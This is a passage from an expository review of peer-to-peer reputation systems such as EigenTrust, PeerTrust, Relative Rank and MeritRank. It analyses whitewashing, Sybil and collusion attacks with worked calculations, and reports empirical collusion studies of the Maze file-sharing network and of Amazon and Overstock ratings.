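Requesters therefore get bad files 14.5% of the time instead of 5%. Creating more identities does not raise this rate, because the reserve never exceeds 10% of choices.

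Fake identities can still crowd out honest newcomers, because both compete for the same 10% reserve. If ten honest newcomers answer a request and no fake identities do, each has a 1% chance of being selected. If 990 fake identities also answer, that chance falls to 0.01%. A larger reserve would help the newcomers, but it would expose requesters to more bad files.

The number of identities a malicious peer holds matters more than whether it replaces them after each bad file, because EigenTrust already puts known malicious peers in the same pool as newcomers. In this narrow sense, EigenTrust meets its designers' goal that a malicious peer should gain nothing by changing its name.

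### Why free identities make newcomers suspect

In PeerTrust, a peer can benefit from whitewashing, which means rejoining under a new identity. A peer whose cheating has lowered its score to 0.2 can generate a new key pair and return with no ratings. If the network gives newcomers a default score of 0.5, the cheater's score rises, but if the default is 0, honest newcomers cannot pass any threshold above 0. Xiong and Liu listed whitewashing as an unsolved risk and left it for future work.

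*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) gives an economic analysis of the problem of admitting newcomers. In its model, players meet in random pairs, and each can cooperate or cheat. If both cooperate, each gets 1, and if both cheat, each gets 0. A player who cheats a cooperative partner gets 2, while the partner loses 1. Everyone can see the full history of every identity. In each round, a fixed share of players leaves and newcomers replace them.

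If players cannot change identity, they can sustain almost complete cooperation with a simple rule, which is to cheat only those who broke the rule in the previous round. A player who breaks it gains 1 at once but loses 2 in the next round. With free identities, that player can return as a newcomer and escape the punishment.

The community could instead threaten to stop cooperating altogether after a single act of cheating. The threat would deter a rational player, but in a large community somebody will eventually cheat by mistake or out of malice, and cooperation would collapse.

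In Friedman and Resnick's more robust solution, newcomers "pay their dues" by cooperating while established players cheat them, often enough that a player loses as much by starting again as a newcomer as they gain by cheating. If 10% of players leave in each round, established players have to cheat newcomers in about 58% of rounds. The average payoff then falls from 1 to about 0.95 per round, and genuine newcomers, who have done nothing wrong, bear most of the loss.

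Friedman and Resnick proved that, in a large population where mistakes are rare but do happen, no stable arrangement does substantially better than one that transfers value from newcomers to established players. An established identity has to be worth enough more than a new one to stop players from cheating and returning under a new name. The transfer creates this difference with the least waste. Arrangements in which newcomers start with small transactions among themselves waste more, because nobody receives what the newcomers give up.

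Real communities put newcomers at a disadvantage in various ways. Among people who traded cards for the game *Magic* online, the trader without a reputation had to send the cards first. In EigenTrust, newcomers have to wait for requesters to choose them. They can download freely in the meantime, so the wait mainly burdens peers that want to upload, unless the network also gives peers with high scores faster downloads.

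### Entry fees, puzzles and lasting identities

An entry fee makes every new identity costly, so established members no longer need to mistreat newcomers. The community can share the fees among its members, although people who stay only briefly will not get their money back.

The same fee matters less to rich players than to poor ones. Suppose players stay for ten rounds on average, so that full cooperation is worth about 10 to each, and that cheating once gains 1. If rich players care about money a hundredth as much as poor players do, a fee has to exceed 100 to deter them from cheating, which is ten times what a poor player can expect to gain from taking part. Friedman and Resnick concluded that even the best fee will often shut out some players and still fail to deter the richest.

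Kamvar and colleagues proposed requiring newcomers to solve a puzzle that a computer cannot solve. Their example was Yahoo! Mail, which made people read text from an image before they could open an account. These puzzles, called CAPTCHAs, are supposed to be easy for people and hard for programs.

Text puzzles no longer keep programs out. *HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested eight AI models on ten types of CAPTCHA. Four of the models read the text correctly every time, and the best model averaged 90% across all ten types. The models did worse when the test also checked whether their clicks and drags formed a valid way of solving the puzzle, with a best average of 45% across the eight types that had such checks. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested.

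An attacker that solves only 45% of CAPTCHAs but can try again would need about 2.2 attempts per identity on average, so a CAPTCHA would add at most a little computing time. The EigenTrust paper also does not discuss who would set the puzzles and check the answers in a network without a central server.

Friedman and Resnick preferred to give people the option of a lasting identity. An intermediary checks a person's real identity and certifies one pseudonym per person in a given community. The intermediary uses a blind signature, which works like signing a sealed envelope with carbon paper inside, so it never learns which pseudonym it certified. People can still join under ordinary pseudonyms, but others have reason to distrust them. In the model, this restores cooperation except for occasional mistakes, without excluding the poor.

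The scheme needs an authority that can verify real identities, which conflicts with EigenTrust's goal of letting peers enforce the rules themselves. A person could also use friends' identities to obtain several pseudonyms. The community must also decide how widely each pseudonym applies. If one pseudonym covers every auction site, a cheat cannot escape a bad record by moving to another site, but buyers can connect sales that an honest seller would prefer to keep separate.

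### Scores that reward being busy

A buyer in a marketplace often has a single offer and must decide whether to accept it. EigenTrust scores are shares of a fixed total, so they cannot show whether a seller is good enough. *Resisting Sybils in Peer-to-peer Markets* (Traupman, 2007) identifies a further problem: an honest trader's score grows roughly in proportion to its number of transactions.

Suppose each satisfied buyer adds about 0.0001 to a seller's score, and each buyer deals with a seller only once, so normalisation discards the bad ratings. A seller with 75 good ratings and 25 bad ones scores 0.0075. A new seller with ten good ratings and no bad ones scores 0.001. If buyers choose sellers in proportion to their scores, they will pick the worse seller more than seven times as often as the new one.

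In Traupman's simulated markets, the scores of honest traders rose with experience, starting from about 0.0015 for pre-trusted traders and 0 for the others. The scores of dishonest traders stayed near these starting values however much they traded. A single threshold low enough to admit inexperienced honest traders would therefore also admit pre-trusted cheats.

Traupman's solution, Relative Rank, compares traders with others of equal experience:

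1. It runs EigenTrust and separates the pre-trusted traders from the others.
2. Within each group, it finds the highest score among traders with the same number of ratings, counting good and bad ones. It repeats this for every number of ratings and fits a straight line to these top scores.
3. It compares each trader's score with the value on the line for that trader's number of ratings.

If the line in the example rises by 0.0001 per rating, the busy seller gets 0.0075 / 0.01 = 0.75 and the new one gets 0.001 / 0.001 = 1. Bad ratings matter again because they raise a trader's expected score but not its actual score.

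Traupman tested Relative Rank in a market where 95% of traders behaved honestly about 98% of the time and the rest only 2% of the time. When everyone could trade, both sides behaved honestly in 86.6% of transactions. When traders needed a Relative Rank of about 0.4 to 0.6 to trade, the figure rose to 95.6%, close to the 96% expected if only the honest group traded. Raising the threshold further did not help significantly, so the method was much better at excluding habitual cheats than at detecting small differences in honesty.

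Relative Rank only compares traders with one another, so if every seller in a market cheats a quarter of the time, the best of them will still have a rank near 1. A newcomer with no ratings has no meaningful rank, so the market needs a separate rule for admitting newcomers. Someone also has to collect every trader's score and number of ratings to fit the line, which is easier for a marketplace operator than for a network like Gnutella.

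### Scores with an absolute meaning

The measure that Simone and colleagues proposed, with its fixed scale from 0 to 1, keeps EigenTrust's chains of trust. It first turns each rater's record of a seller into a value on this scale. If all transactions are equally important, the value is:

v = 1/2 + (positive ratings − negative ratings) / (2 × all ratings)

In the earlier example, Alice rated three sellers 1,000 times each, and EigenTrust produced the same result for two very different sets of ratings. This measure gives Charlie 0.5045 for nine positive ratings and 0.95 for 900. It gives David 0.05 when 900 of his ratings are negative and 0.5 when his positive and negative ratings are equal in number.

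The measure then averages these values, giving more weight to raters with higher reputations. With a as the restart weight, user i's reputation is:

r(i) = (1 − a) × [Σⱼ r(j) v(j,i) / Σⱼ r(j)] + a s(i)

Here v(j,i) is rater j's value for i, and s(i) is a starting value from 0 to 1 set by a central authority. Simone and colleagues proved that exactly one list of reputations between 0 and 1 satisfies the formula. The reputations do not have to add up to 1, so they can all be high in an honest market and all be low in a dishonest one.

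The formula divides by the sum of all reputations in every round, the kind of rescaling that EigenTrust's normalisation avoids. Simone and colleagues assume that the central authority does the whole calculation. Slander also works again, because negative ratings count. In their simulations, a single slanderer changed its victim's score about ten times as much as a self-promoter could change its own.

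Experience also still affects the scores, because a user who has never dealt with a seller is counted as giving it a neutral rating of 0.5. Suppose all raters have equal reputations. A new seller with a value of 1 from 5% of users averages 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.525. A busy seller with a value of 0.7 from 60% of users averages 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.62. If both have the same starting value, the busy, mediocre seller ranks higher.

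Simone and colleagues wanted newcomers to have neither an advantage nor a penalty, and called whitewashing "not critical" because new users start with neutral ratings. Friedman and Resnick's result suggests that a network with free identities cannot meet both aims. A cheat whom 30% of users rate 0 averages 0.35, but can return under a new name and average 0.5.

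## Fake identities and the dependence on pre-trusted peers

A malicious peer can use fake identities one after another, by rejoining under a new name, or run many at once and have them rate one another, which is called a Sybil attack. EigenTrust limits what the attacker can gain from a Sybil attack because all trust starts from the pre-trusted peers. This limit holds only while those peers stay honest.

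### How a peer raises its own score

Suppose peer X has earned some positive ratings honestly. It creates a fake identity, S, gives S all its trust, and has S give all its trust back. A random visitor who arrives at X now moves to S and back to X unless a restart occurs on the way. The probability of returning is (1 − a)², and every return brings the same chance of another. The average number of visits to X per arrival is therefore:

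1 / (1 − (1 − a)²)

With a = 0.2, X gets 1 / (1 − 0.64) = 2.8 visits per arrival. It would get one if its visitors never came back before the next restart, so the fake identity can multiply X's score by up to 2.8. The multiplier is 3.6 at a = 0.15 and 1.3 at a = 0.5.

The earlier four-peer collusion example is the same attack if Y is X's fake identity. X's trust rises there from 0.066 to 0.146, an increase of less than 2.8 times, because the trust that X and Y keep no longer reaches B, so B has less to pass on to X.

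Once S receives all of X's trust, further identities do not raise X's score.

PeerTrust has no such limit. In the earlier PSM example, ten reports from one accomplice raised a cheat's score from 0.36 to 0.85. Ten equally credible fake identities, each filing one report, would have the same effect, and a hundred would raise the score to 0.98.

### Traupman's simulations

Traupman tested three uses of fake identities against EigenTrust in a simulated marketplace. Each result is an average over 100 attackers, ten in each of ten runs.

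In the first attack, the attacker and its fake identities rated one another, as X and S do. One fake identity raised the attacker's score measurably, and with 50 the score more than doubled. The number mattered because an attacker that has also rated honest traders gives them part of its trust, and each added fake identity reduces that part. Suppose the attacker has rated ten honest traders and gives each fake identity the same local trust as each honest trader. With a = 0.15, the value in Traupman's experiments, one fake identity gets 1/11 of the attacker's trust and raises the attacker's score by about 7%. Fifty get 50/60 and multiply the score by 2.5. If nobody checks the reported transactions, the attacker can instead report a thousand good ones with a single fake identity, which multiplies the score by 3.5.

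In the second attack, attackers rated fake identities that rated nobody. The attackers' scores fell on average, whatever the number of identities. An attacker might hope to gain this way because a score is a share of all visits, and the fake identities send the visitor back to the start before it reaches other peers. But EigenTrust passes the trust of a peer that has rated nobody to the pre-trusted peers, and a visitor that restarts there is unlikely to return to the attacker soon.

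In the third attack, the attacker used the same arrangement to cheat through the fake identities. It discarded each one after it received bad ratings, while its main identity received none. The fake identities received positive scores, though each score was slightly lower when there were more of them. Those created by a pre-trusted peer scored nine times as high on average as those created by an ordinary peer, and creating them lowered the pre-trusted peer's own score by only about 5%.

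To stop the first attack, Traupman proposed RAW, a random walk in which the visitor cannot return to a peer before the next restart. As with Hopcroft and Sheldon's measure, which counts only first visits, a loop doesn't raise a peer's score. The second attack could still help in theory, but Traupman proved that it cannot multiply a score by more than about 2.6 at a = 0.15. Reaching that limit would require every walk to start at a single peer that has rated only the attacker. RAW takes more computation because each step depends on where the visitor has already been, so the network has to simulate many walks instead of repeating one simple update.

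### Copying the whole network

In *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, Cheng and Friedman (2005) proved that no symmetric scoring method can resist Sybil attacks, except trivial methods such as giving every peer the same score. A method is symmetric if its scores depend only on the pattern of ratings and not on who the peers are.

An attacker can defeat such methods by duplicating the network. Suppose the attacker owns peer v, which ranks below peer w. The attacker creates a fake copy of every peer and has the copies rate one another exactly as the originals do. The network now has two identical halves, so a symmetric method must give w and its copy the same score. The attacker controls that copy, and so has an identity that ranks level with w. The attack requires only free identities and knowledge of the existing ratings, not help from honest peers.

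For example, if the restart and the default for peers without ratings spread trust equally over everyone, the three peers in the explanation of EigenTrust score 0.427 (A), 0.389 (B) and 0.184 (C). If C's owner copies the whole network, A and its copy score 0.213 each, B and its copy 0.195 each, and C and its copy 0.092 each. The owner now controls C and all three copies, which raises the owner's share of all trust from 18% to 59%.

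Traupman argues that the theorem covers EigenTrust because the pre-trusted peers are the same for every query, so all observers see the same scores. But the theorem's symmetry is between the peers being scored, not between observers. If A is pre-trusted and its copy is not, the two are not interchangeable. No chain of positive ratings leads from A to any of the three copies, so they all score zero and the copying attack fails.

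The theorem therefore does not apply to EigenTrust with a fixed list of pre-trusted peers. It still covers versions that spread the restart equally over all peers, which is another reason to treat them as a different and weaker method. Traupman is still right that EigenTrust is not Sybil-proof. The loop between X and S shows that an attacker can multiply trust it has earned, even though pre-trusted peers prevent it from creating trust out of nothing.

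### Scores from one observer's viewpoint

Cheng and Friedman also showed that a method can resist Sybil attacks if it meets certain conditions and scores peers from one observer's viewpoint, by following paths or flows of ratings outward from that observer.

The best-known method of this kind is maximum flow. It treats each rating as a pipe whose width is the amount of trust, and a peer's score is the largest amount that can flow to it from the observer. Suppose at most 10 units can reach peer X. If X gives a fake identity a rating of 1,000, the identity still gets at most 10, because everything that reaches it must pass through X.

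*Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* (Stannat, Ileri and colleagues, 2021) concludes that maximum flow prevents attackers from improving their score or rank. The claim about rank is too strong. Suppose the maximum flow from the observer is 5 units to X and 6 to a rival, who receives 3 directly and 3 through X. If X withdraws its rating of the rival, the rival's score falls to 3 and X, still at 5, moves ahead.

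Maximum flow is also slow to compute. Computing one score in a network of 1,000 peers with 20 ratings each could take on the order of 100 million steps, based on the running time Traupman cites. A round of EigenTrust takes about 20,000 steps and updates every score.

A more serious weakness is that a peer can use the same good standing to obtain work through several fake identities. Seuken and Parkes (2014), in *Sybil-proof Accounting Mechanisms with Transitive Trust*, give an example from a network whose members work for one another and serve those with the highest scores first. Peer j has done 10 units of work for peer i and received 10 in return. It then creates three fake identities and reports that each did 10 units of work for it. Each can use j's good standing to obtain 10 units of work from i, and serving one does not lower the scores of the other two.

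The scheme in this example, Drop-Edge, tries to prevent lying by ignoring reports from any peer that is currently asking for work. But j can avoid asking while its fake identities ask instead. Seuken and Parkes proved more generally that if a peer that trusts j will also serve any number of others that j vouches for, j can profit from a Sybil attack without limit. They found a method with a weaker form of transitive trust that resists the most profitable attacks, but showed that even weak transitive trust allows smaller ones.

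Each peer can also run EigenTrust with itself as the only pre-trusted peer, which gives trust scores from its own viewpoint. The network then needs no shared list of pre-trusted peers, but a thousand peers need a thousand calculations, and a newcomer learns nothing until it has rated another peer. The scores also depend on which peers received good files from the attacker. In the four-peer network with a = 0.2, X and Y hold 26% of all trust when A runs the calculation and 33% when B does, because X sent its good files to B.

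Traupman suggested an arrangement that needs less computation. The market's administrators calculate and store the scores from many single starting points, and each user averages the results for the starting points it chooses. A user can leave out the trader it is judging and that trader's immediate neighbours, which makes it much harder for a trader to exploit being a starting point. But the administrators still decide which starting points users can choose from.

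### Limiting the profit from an attack

Stannat and colleagues asked whether the profit from a Sybil attack can grow without limit. They measure profit as the total score of all the attacker's identities, and cost as the score the attacker would have earned through real work with a single identity. An attack is "strongly beneficial" if it yields a profit at no cost, or if the ratio of profit to cost grows without limit as the attacker adds identities.

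Under maximum flow, a hundred fake identities with 10 units each give X a total of 100 times what its work earned, and a thousand raise that total to 1,000 times what its work earned. Maximum flow therefore allows strongly beneficial attacks, even though no single identity scores higher than X.

An earlier proof by Seuken and Parkes (2011) seemed to rule out any reasonable defence against such attacks. Stannat and colleagues found that the proof left out the work the attacker had first done for an honest peer. With that work included, the ratio of the attacker's gain to its work is finite. They restored the impossibility result for a narrower class of methods, in which adding more fake identities beside the first never lowers the first one's score.

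They also proved that a method prevents strongly beneficial attacks, measured in scores, if it meets these conditions:

- A peer has a positive score only if a chain of ratings leads to it from the observer.
- Fake identities that the attacker rates side by side share the score that one of them would have received alone.
- The total score of a chain of fake identities stays finite, however long the chain is.
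- Trust passed along a chain cannot exceed the weakest link.
- Several paths to a peer cannot give it more than the sum of what each would give by itself.

Methods based on random walks, such as EigenTrust, typically share trust in the way the second condition requires. The drawback is that honest peers have to share it too. If a well-connected peer recommends ten equally good providers, each gets a tenth of the trust it would have received as the only one recommended.

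Limiting a peer's score does not necessarily limit the harm it can do. If everyone serves the peer with the highest score, a peer with only a slight lead can receive all the service. Stannat and colleagues note that PageRank started from one observer is safe by their measure of scores, but an attacker with one fake identity and a loop of large ratings can still obtain unlimited work. Their result for scores extends to work only if work stays roughly proportional to score, which they assume.

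In *MeritRank*, Nasrulin, Ishmaev and Pouwelse (2022) accept that an open network cannot prevent every Sybil attack and try to limit an attacker's gain to a constant factor. They conjecture that no reputation system can be free of trusted parties, applicable to any kind of contribution and fully resistant to Sybil attacks at the same time.

EigenTrust already has two of MeritRank's main components. Both systems divide each rater's feedback into shares and end the random walk with a fixed probability at each step. MeritRank adds connectivity decay, which penalises a peer if too large a proportion of the walks that reach it pass through the same intermediary. This penalises fake identities, which usually depend on a single link to the honest network, but an honest newcomer with one satisfied customer loses the same proportion of its score.

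Nasrulin and colleagues tested the method on three years of forum activity in MakerDAO, an online organisation whose members govern it by voting. The data covered 2,057 users and 35,853 links between them. Each week, the walks started from the ten users with the highest reputations, one of whom was the attacker. The test therefore resembles the capture of a pre-trusted peer more than an attack by an outsider.

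Ending walks early limited the attacker's gain, especially for the methods based on random walks. Connectivity decay reduced the gain further and changed other users' scores less. The paper reports that a decay setting of 0 removed the gain completely, but under its formula 0 applies no penalty, and a setting of 1 would be needed. Letting old feedback fade increased the attacker's gain because it gave more weight to new ratings, and the attacker could add new identities every week.

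### Making influence cost money

*Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) replaced ratings with records of real payments. Its dataset contains 66 million payments, worth $6.1 million in total, that buyers made through x402, a protocol that lets AI agents pay for online services. The median payment was one cent.

Anduin scores a new provider from one buyer's viewpoint. It finds other customers of the providers the buyer already pays, then looks at whom else those customers pay. The basic version measures the maximum flow along these routes. A fake customer can pay a fake provider any amount at almost no cost, since the attacker keeps the money. But to appear on a route, the fake customer must also pay a provider that the buyer already uses. Ramji and colleagues proved that an attacker that spends m dollars at such providers cannot give its own provider a score above m, however many identities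 it creates.

The basic version was a poor guide to new providers because, for 78% of buyers, it gave several of them the same score. The preferred version lets several customers of the same provider count separately. The researchers tested it on 813 buyers who later paid a provider that was new to them, and calculated how much an attacker would have to spend to rank first on all their lists.

| Method | Buyers whose next new provider it ranked first | Cost of first place for all 813 buyers |
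|---|---|---|
| Count a provider's customers | 3.7% | $217,539 |
| Count customers who share a provider with the buyer | 23.2% | $358 |
| Anduin, basic version | 4.8% | $4,673 |
| Anduin, preferred version | 22.8% | $8,259 |

Attacking the preferred version costs 20% of what the 813 buyers spent in 90 days. Attacks on selected buyers are cheaper. Ranking first for the largest buyer, who spent $12,612, costs $291, or 2.3% of that amount. Reaching the top 25 for all the buyers costs $554.

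The proof assumes that the attacker controls none of the providers the buyer already pays, and that no honest customer has ever paid the attacker's provider. It therefore does not cover a provider that first earns real customers and then cheats or promotes accomplices, as spies do in EigenTrust. Payments also show which providers buyers chose, but not whether the buyers were satisfied. A buyer with no payment history gets no scores.

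### What one captured pre-trusted peer can do

EigenTrust's protection against copied networks depends entirely on the list of pre-trusted peers. Somebody has to draw up this list, and every score manager has to accept it, so Stannat and colleagues do not consider EigenTrust fully distributed.

Suppose there are k pre-trusted peers and an attacker captures one. The captured peer gives all its trust to fake identities, which give all theirs back. The earlier equation for a collective's total score W, where f is the trust that outsiders direct to the group, then gains one term for the captured peer's part of the restart, a/k:

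W = (1 − a)(W + f) + a/k

Solving for W gives:

W = 1/k + ((1 − a)/a) f

The group holds 1/k of all trust even if no honest peer trusts it. This share does not depend on the restart weight a, so raising a, which weakens ordinary collectives, does not help. The simulated network of Kamvar and colleagues had three pre-trusted peers, so capturing one could give a group a third of all trust.

A longer list of pre-trusted peers reduces the damage from each captured peer but makes it more likely that at least one is captured. The table assumes that each peer on the list has a 2% chance of being dishonest, independently of the others.

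| Pre-trusted peers | Share of trust held by one captured peer's group | Chance that at least one is dishonest |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 33% | 6% |
| 10 | 10% | 18% |
| 100 | 1% | 87% |

In every row, dishonest members hold an average share of 2% through the restart. A longer list replaces a small risk of severe loss with a near certainty of minor losses, which a network can probably withstand more easily.

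The captured peer can cheat through fake identities instead of doing so itself. In Traupman's simulations, Relative Rank made ordinary attackers' fake identities useless, but those created by a pre-trusted peer still got high scores. With 25 such identities, an attacker could commit about three frauds through each before its score fell too low.

Equally good honest peers can also receive different scores, because trust concentrates near the pre-trusted peers. Suppose every peer divides its trust equally among ten others that nobody else has rated. With a = 0.2, each step away from a pre-trusted peer multiplies a score by 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08, so a provider two steps away scores 8% as much as an equally good one that is one step away. The many overlapping paths in real networks soften this effect, but an attacker still gains most by serving the pre-trusted peers and their direct acquaintances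 well.

### Replacing the pre-trusted peers

Xiong and Liu object that a network may have no peers it can trust from the start. This objection is strongest for open networks that grow without an organiser. Several later methods try to use the ratings to find trustworthy peers.

PowerTrust, a relative of EigenTrust, regularly elects the peers with the highest reputations to serve in place of pre-trusted peers. HonestPeer, a 2015 modification of EigenTrust, also relies on the peers that currently have the highest scores. Both assume that the top-ranked peers are honest before those peers have had a chance to protect the ranking.

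For example, in the four-peer network with a restart weight of 0.05, X has a score of 0.333 and A has 0.180. If the network elected its highest-ranked peer to replace A, it would choose X. X and Y trust only each other, so they would end up with all the trust in the network.

*Absolute Trust* tested PowerTrust with peers that behaved well until they earned good reputations, then cheated. The proportion of authentic downloads fell rapidly as these peers approached a quarter of the network, because some of them had won election.

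Absolute Trust itself does without pre-trusted or elected peers. Each rater gives a provider a local trust value from 1 for bad files to 10 for good ones. The method averages these values, giving more weight to raters with higher scores. It then combines this average, M, with a second one, R, which summarises how trustworthy the raters themselves are. With the settings in the paper's simulations, the score is:

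t = (M³ × R)^(1/4)

Good ratings from untrustworthy peers therefore count for less. Like EigenTrust and TVM, the method assumes that good providers usually rate honestly. The paper argues that this assumption holds as long as the peers are not competitors.

In simulations with 100 peers, Absolute Trust led to more authentic downloads than EigenTrust and PowerTrust. The attackers included up to six malicious collectives, each with 5% of the peers. But the paper does not test fake identities, and the formula offers little protection against them. Suppose an attacker creates two identities that nobody else has rated, and each rates the other 10. EigenTrust would give both a score of zero. Under Absolute Trust, M is 10 for both, and R is the other identity's score. If both start at 5.5, the middle of the scale, their scores rise to 8.6 after the first round and 9.6 after the second, and continue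 towards 10, the highest possible score. The simulated peers accepted any provider with a score above 5.5.

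## Evidence from real networks and present uses

Most of the evidence so far comes from simulations. Their designers choose the attacks and can leave out damaging ones, as the tests of Absolute Trust left out fake identities. Real cheats choose their own methods, and honest users have habits a designer may not think of. Records of real networks capture both kinds of behavior, although they rarely prove who was cheating.

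### Collusion in Maze

Researchers at Peking University built and ran Maze, a file-sharing network with more than 1.4 million registered users. Users downloaded files directly from one another, but a central server kept the index and logged every transfer. In *An Empirical Study of Collusion Behavior in the Maze P2P File-Sharing System* (2007), Lian, Zhang and colleagues searched about a month of logs from early 2005 for signs of collusion. The logs covered 161,000 users, 32 million transfers and 437 terabytes of data.

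The file-sharing network Maze, which used neither EigenTrust nor PeerTrust, gave users 1.5 points per megabyte uploaded and deducted at most 1 point per megabyte downloaded. Users with more points got faster downloads. The users had voted for this imbalance to encourage uploading, but it let two people earn points by sending each other files they did not need. If each sent the other 10 gigabytes, both gained at least 5,000 points.

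A single user could also collude by opening "spam accounts" and using them to download from a main account. Each new account started with 4,096 points. Maze deducted fewer points per megabyte for large files, so with 800-megabyte files these points covered nearly 7 gigabytes of downloads and earned the main account more than 10,000 points. Unlike starting again under a new name, this let the user keep the main account's friends list and its place among the network's top contributors.

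Lian and colleagues looked for four patterns in the logs.

| Pattern | What they found | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| One user repeatedly sends another the same files | 148 links with over ten times as much traffic as unique data | Changing one bit of a file hides the repetition |
| Two users exchange more than they upload to everyone else | 73 of 28,000 pairs | Misses larger groups |
| Many accounts on few machines download from one user | Up to 7 accounts per machine, compared with 1 to 2 for most users | Finds only spam accounts |
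| Most of a user's uploads go to one machine | 7 heavy uploaders sent over 60% to one machine | No clear rule for setting the threshold |

One user sent the same 3-gigabyte disc image 29 times. Most colluding groups were pairs. Groups of three or more were rare, but the search for pairs could easily miss them. In a technical report on the same data, Lian and colleagues noted that if N colluders spread their traffic evenly, any two of them exchange only 1/(N − 1) of their uploads. For four colluders this is a third, below the search's threshold of one half.

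No one can tell from the logs what users intended, since two friends may share a lot of files and some users may have moved data between their own computers. The search for repeated files also flagged a user the researchers called Ted, who had uploaded 3.8 terabytes, more than anyone else that month. His repeated uploads went to unrelated internet addresses, so the researchers concluded he was probably honest.

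### Computing EigenTrust from the Maze logs

Lian and colleagues then calculated the scores EigenTrust would have given these users, using a restart weight of 0.1 and ten well-known members of the Maze forum as pre-trusted peers. The logs contained no ratings, so they set each user's local trust in another in proportion to the amount of data downloaded. The experiment therefore shows how EigenTrust spreads trust through a real network, but not how it responds to bad files. The colluders were also trying to earn Maze points and had no reason to adapt to EigenTrust.

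In general, users who uploaded more scored higher. But of the 9,568 users who had uploaded over 10 gigabytes, 551 scored roughly a thousand times lower than others with similar uploads. Of the 14 suspected colluders, one scored zero and some scored low, but many were among the high scorers.

One high-scoring suspect, Larry, had uploaded 29.7 gigabytes, about 29 of them to accomplices. The table gives his score in millionths of all trust, a scale on which the average user had about 6.

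| Uploads counted | Larry's score |
|---|---|
| All | 66 |
| All except 734 kilobytes sent to Ted | 8.2 |
| Also leaving out 200 megabytes sent to other highly reputed users | 0.07 |

Ted, one of the pre-trusted peers, had downloaded only 124 megabytes that month, so Larry's upload of 734 kilobytes earned 0.59% of Ted's trust. The restart alone gave Ted a tenth of 0.1, or 0.01 of all trust. Larry's part of this was 0.9 × 0.01 × 0.0059 = 0.000053, or 53 of the 58 millionths he gained from Ted. If Ted had downloaded a hundred times as much, the same upload would have earned Larry about a hundredth as much trust from him.

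Kamvar and colleagues had argued that camouflage takes attackers a lot of effort because they must upload many good files. Larry needed to upload less than a megabyte, and he may not have planned the camouflage, since people download from whoever has the file they want. Raising the restart weight weakened the colluders in the four-peer example, but it would not have helped against Larry, who received his trust directly from a pre-trusted peer. His score fell when the researchers lowered the weight.

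EigenTrust also gave low scores to users who had done nothing suspicious. Wayne, for example, had supplied files to 722 users on 614 machines, most of them at his own university. Users at the university downloaded 15 terabytes from one another and 5.6 terabytes from outside, while outsiders downloaded only 172 gigabytes from them. This was equal to about 0.04% of the 416 terabytes that outsiders exchanged among themselves.

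The formula for a collective's total score, W, explains the result. Outsiders gave the university very little trust (f), and its members gave 27% of their own trust to outsiders, which lowers the multiplier from 9 to about 2.6. EigenTrust therefore treated the university much like a malicious collective that had earned little outside trust. About 5% of Maze users belonged to such clusters. Two of them had each uploaded more than 300 gigabytes but ranked the same as outsiders who had uploaded less than 10.

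The low score might be reasonable for an outsider who will never download from Wayne, but it misleads his fellow students, and EigenTrust shows both groups the same score. Lian and colleagues found that the share of uploads going to one machine separated the 14 suspects from the two heavy uploaders better than EigenTrust did. The comparison favours their measure, however, because they had used it to help identify the suspects.

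### Multi-level tit-for-tat

Lian, Peng and colleagues, in *Robust Incentives via Multi-level Tit-for-tat* (2006), proposed a compromise between personal experience and a global score. Their method decides whose request an uploader serves first:

1. Users from whom the uploader has downloaded come first.
2. Next come users from whom those users have downloaded.
3. Everyone else follows in order of EigenTrust score.

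At the first level, the uploader ranks users by the share of its own downloads that came from them. At the second level, it multiplies these shares along each chain of users, as EigenTrust does.

The researchers simulated the method on a month of Maze traffic, using the most popular files. The first level covered only about 3% of uploads, because users rarely dealt with the same partners twice. Adding the second level raised coverage to about 60%, which left the other 40% to EigenTrust.

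They then examined where four users would have stood in the queues of the peers they downloaded from over the next two weeks:

- Larry made requests to 73 peers. At 16 of them he still benefited from a highly reputed acquaintance, but at the other 57 he was more than ten times further back than under EigenTrust.
- Wayne moved up at 3 of 14 peers. Two were at his university, and the third was an outsider who had downloaded from him.
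- Cindy, who had exchanged files with a partner to gain points, did no better than under EigenTrust at any of nine peers.
- Ingrid, who had used spam accounts, did better at only one of seven peers, which had downloaded 29 megabytes from her.

Lian and colleagues concluded that the method solved both of EigenTrust's problems. The results for Larry and Wayne show an improvement, but the test covered only four hand-picked users, none of whom had a chance to adapt. A colluder could still reach the second level of many queues by supplying one popular uploader. In 2006 the researchers described the method as ready to deploy, but the 2007 Maze study described their work on better incentives as still under way.

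### Suspicious ratings on Amazon and Overstock

Li, Shen and Sapra, in *Collusion Detection in Reputation Systems for Peer-to-Peer Networks* (2012), looked for collusion in ratings from two online marketplaces. They collected more than 2.1 million ratings of 97 booksellers on Amazon, covering about a year from April 2009. Because a buyer dealt with the same seller once a year on average, they treated more than 20 ratings from one buyer to the same seller as suspicious. They found 18 suspicious sellers and 139 suspicious buyers.

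Li and colleagues infer collusion from these patterns and acknowledge that they have no confirmed cases. Some frequent raters might be innocent, such as a library or book dealer that orders from the same seller every few weeks. Two buyers had each rated one seller more than 20 times, one always with the highest score and the other always with the lowest. Li and colleagues suspected that the first was an accomplice and the second a rival.

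The figures for this seller do not support their conclusion that collusion leads to high reputations. The seller had 21,958 positive ratings and 2,037 negative ones, or 91.5% positive. The most ratings any suspected colluder gave a seller in a year was 55. Removing 55 positive ratings would lower this seller's percentage by only 0.02 points. Even removing 55 for each of the 26 buyers who rated the seller more than 15 times would lower the percentage by only half a point.

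Amazon sellers do not rate buyers, so Li and colleagues used Overstock's auction site to study collusion in groups. They collected ratings from about 100,000 users and displayed a random sample of 500, linking any two users with more than 20 ratings between them. All the suspected colluders worked in pairs. One user could have several partners, but no three users all rated one another frequently.

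This agrees with the Maze study, but the sampling made larger groups very hard to detect. If the sample contained one member of a pair, it had about a 1 in 200 chance of containing the other. For a group of three, the chance of containing both other members was about 1 in 40,000. Both studies show that suspicious pairs exist, but neither reliably estimates how common larger groups are.

### From file sharing to other networks

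Neither EigenTrust nor PeerTrust seems to have been widely used in the file-sharing networks of its time. The Maze researchers named BitTorrent and eMule as successful networks with incentives, and peers in both relied on their own experience instead of shared scores. Xiong and Liu planned to use PeerTrust in PeerCQ, a system for monitoring information on the web, and HyperBee, a peer-to-peer search engine.

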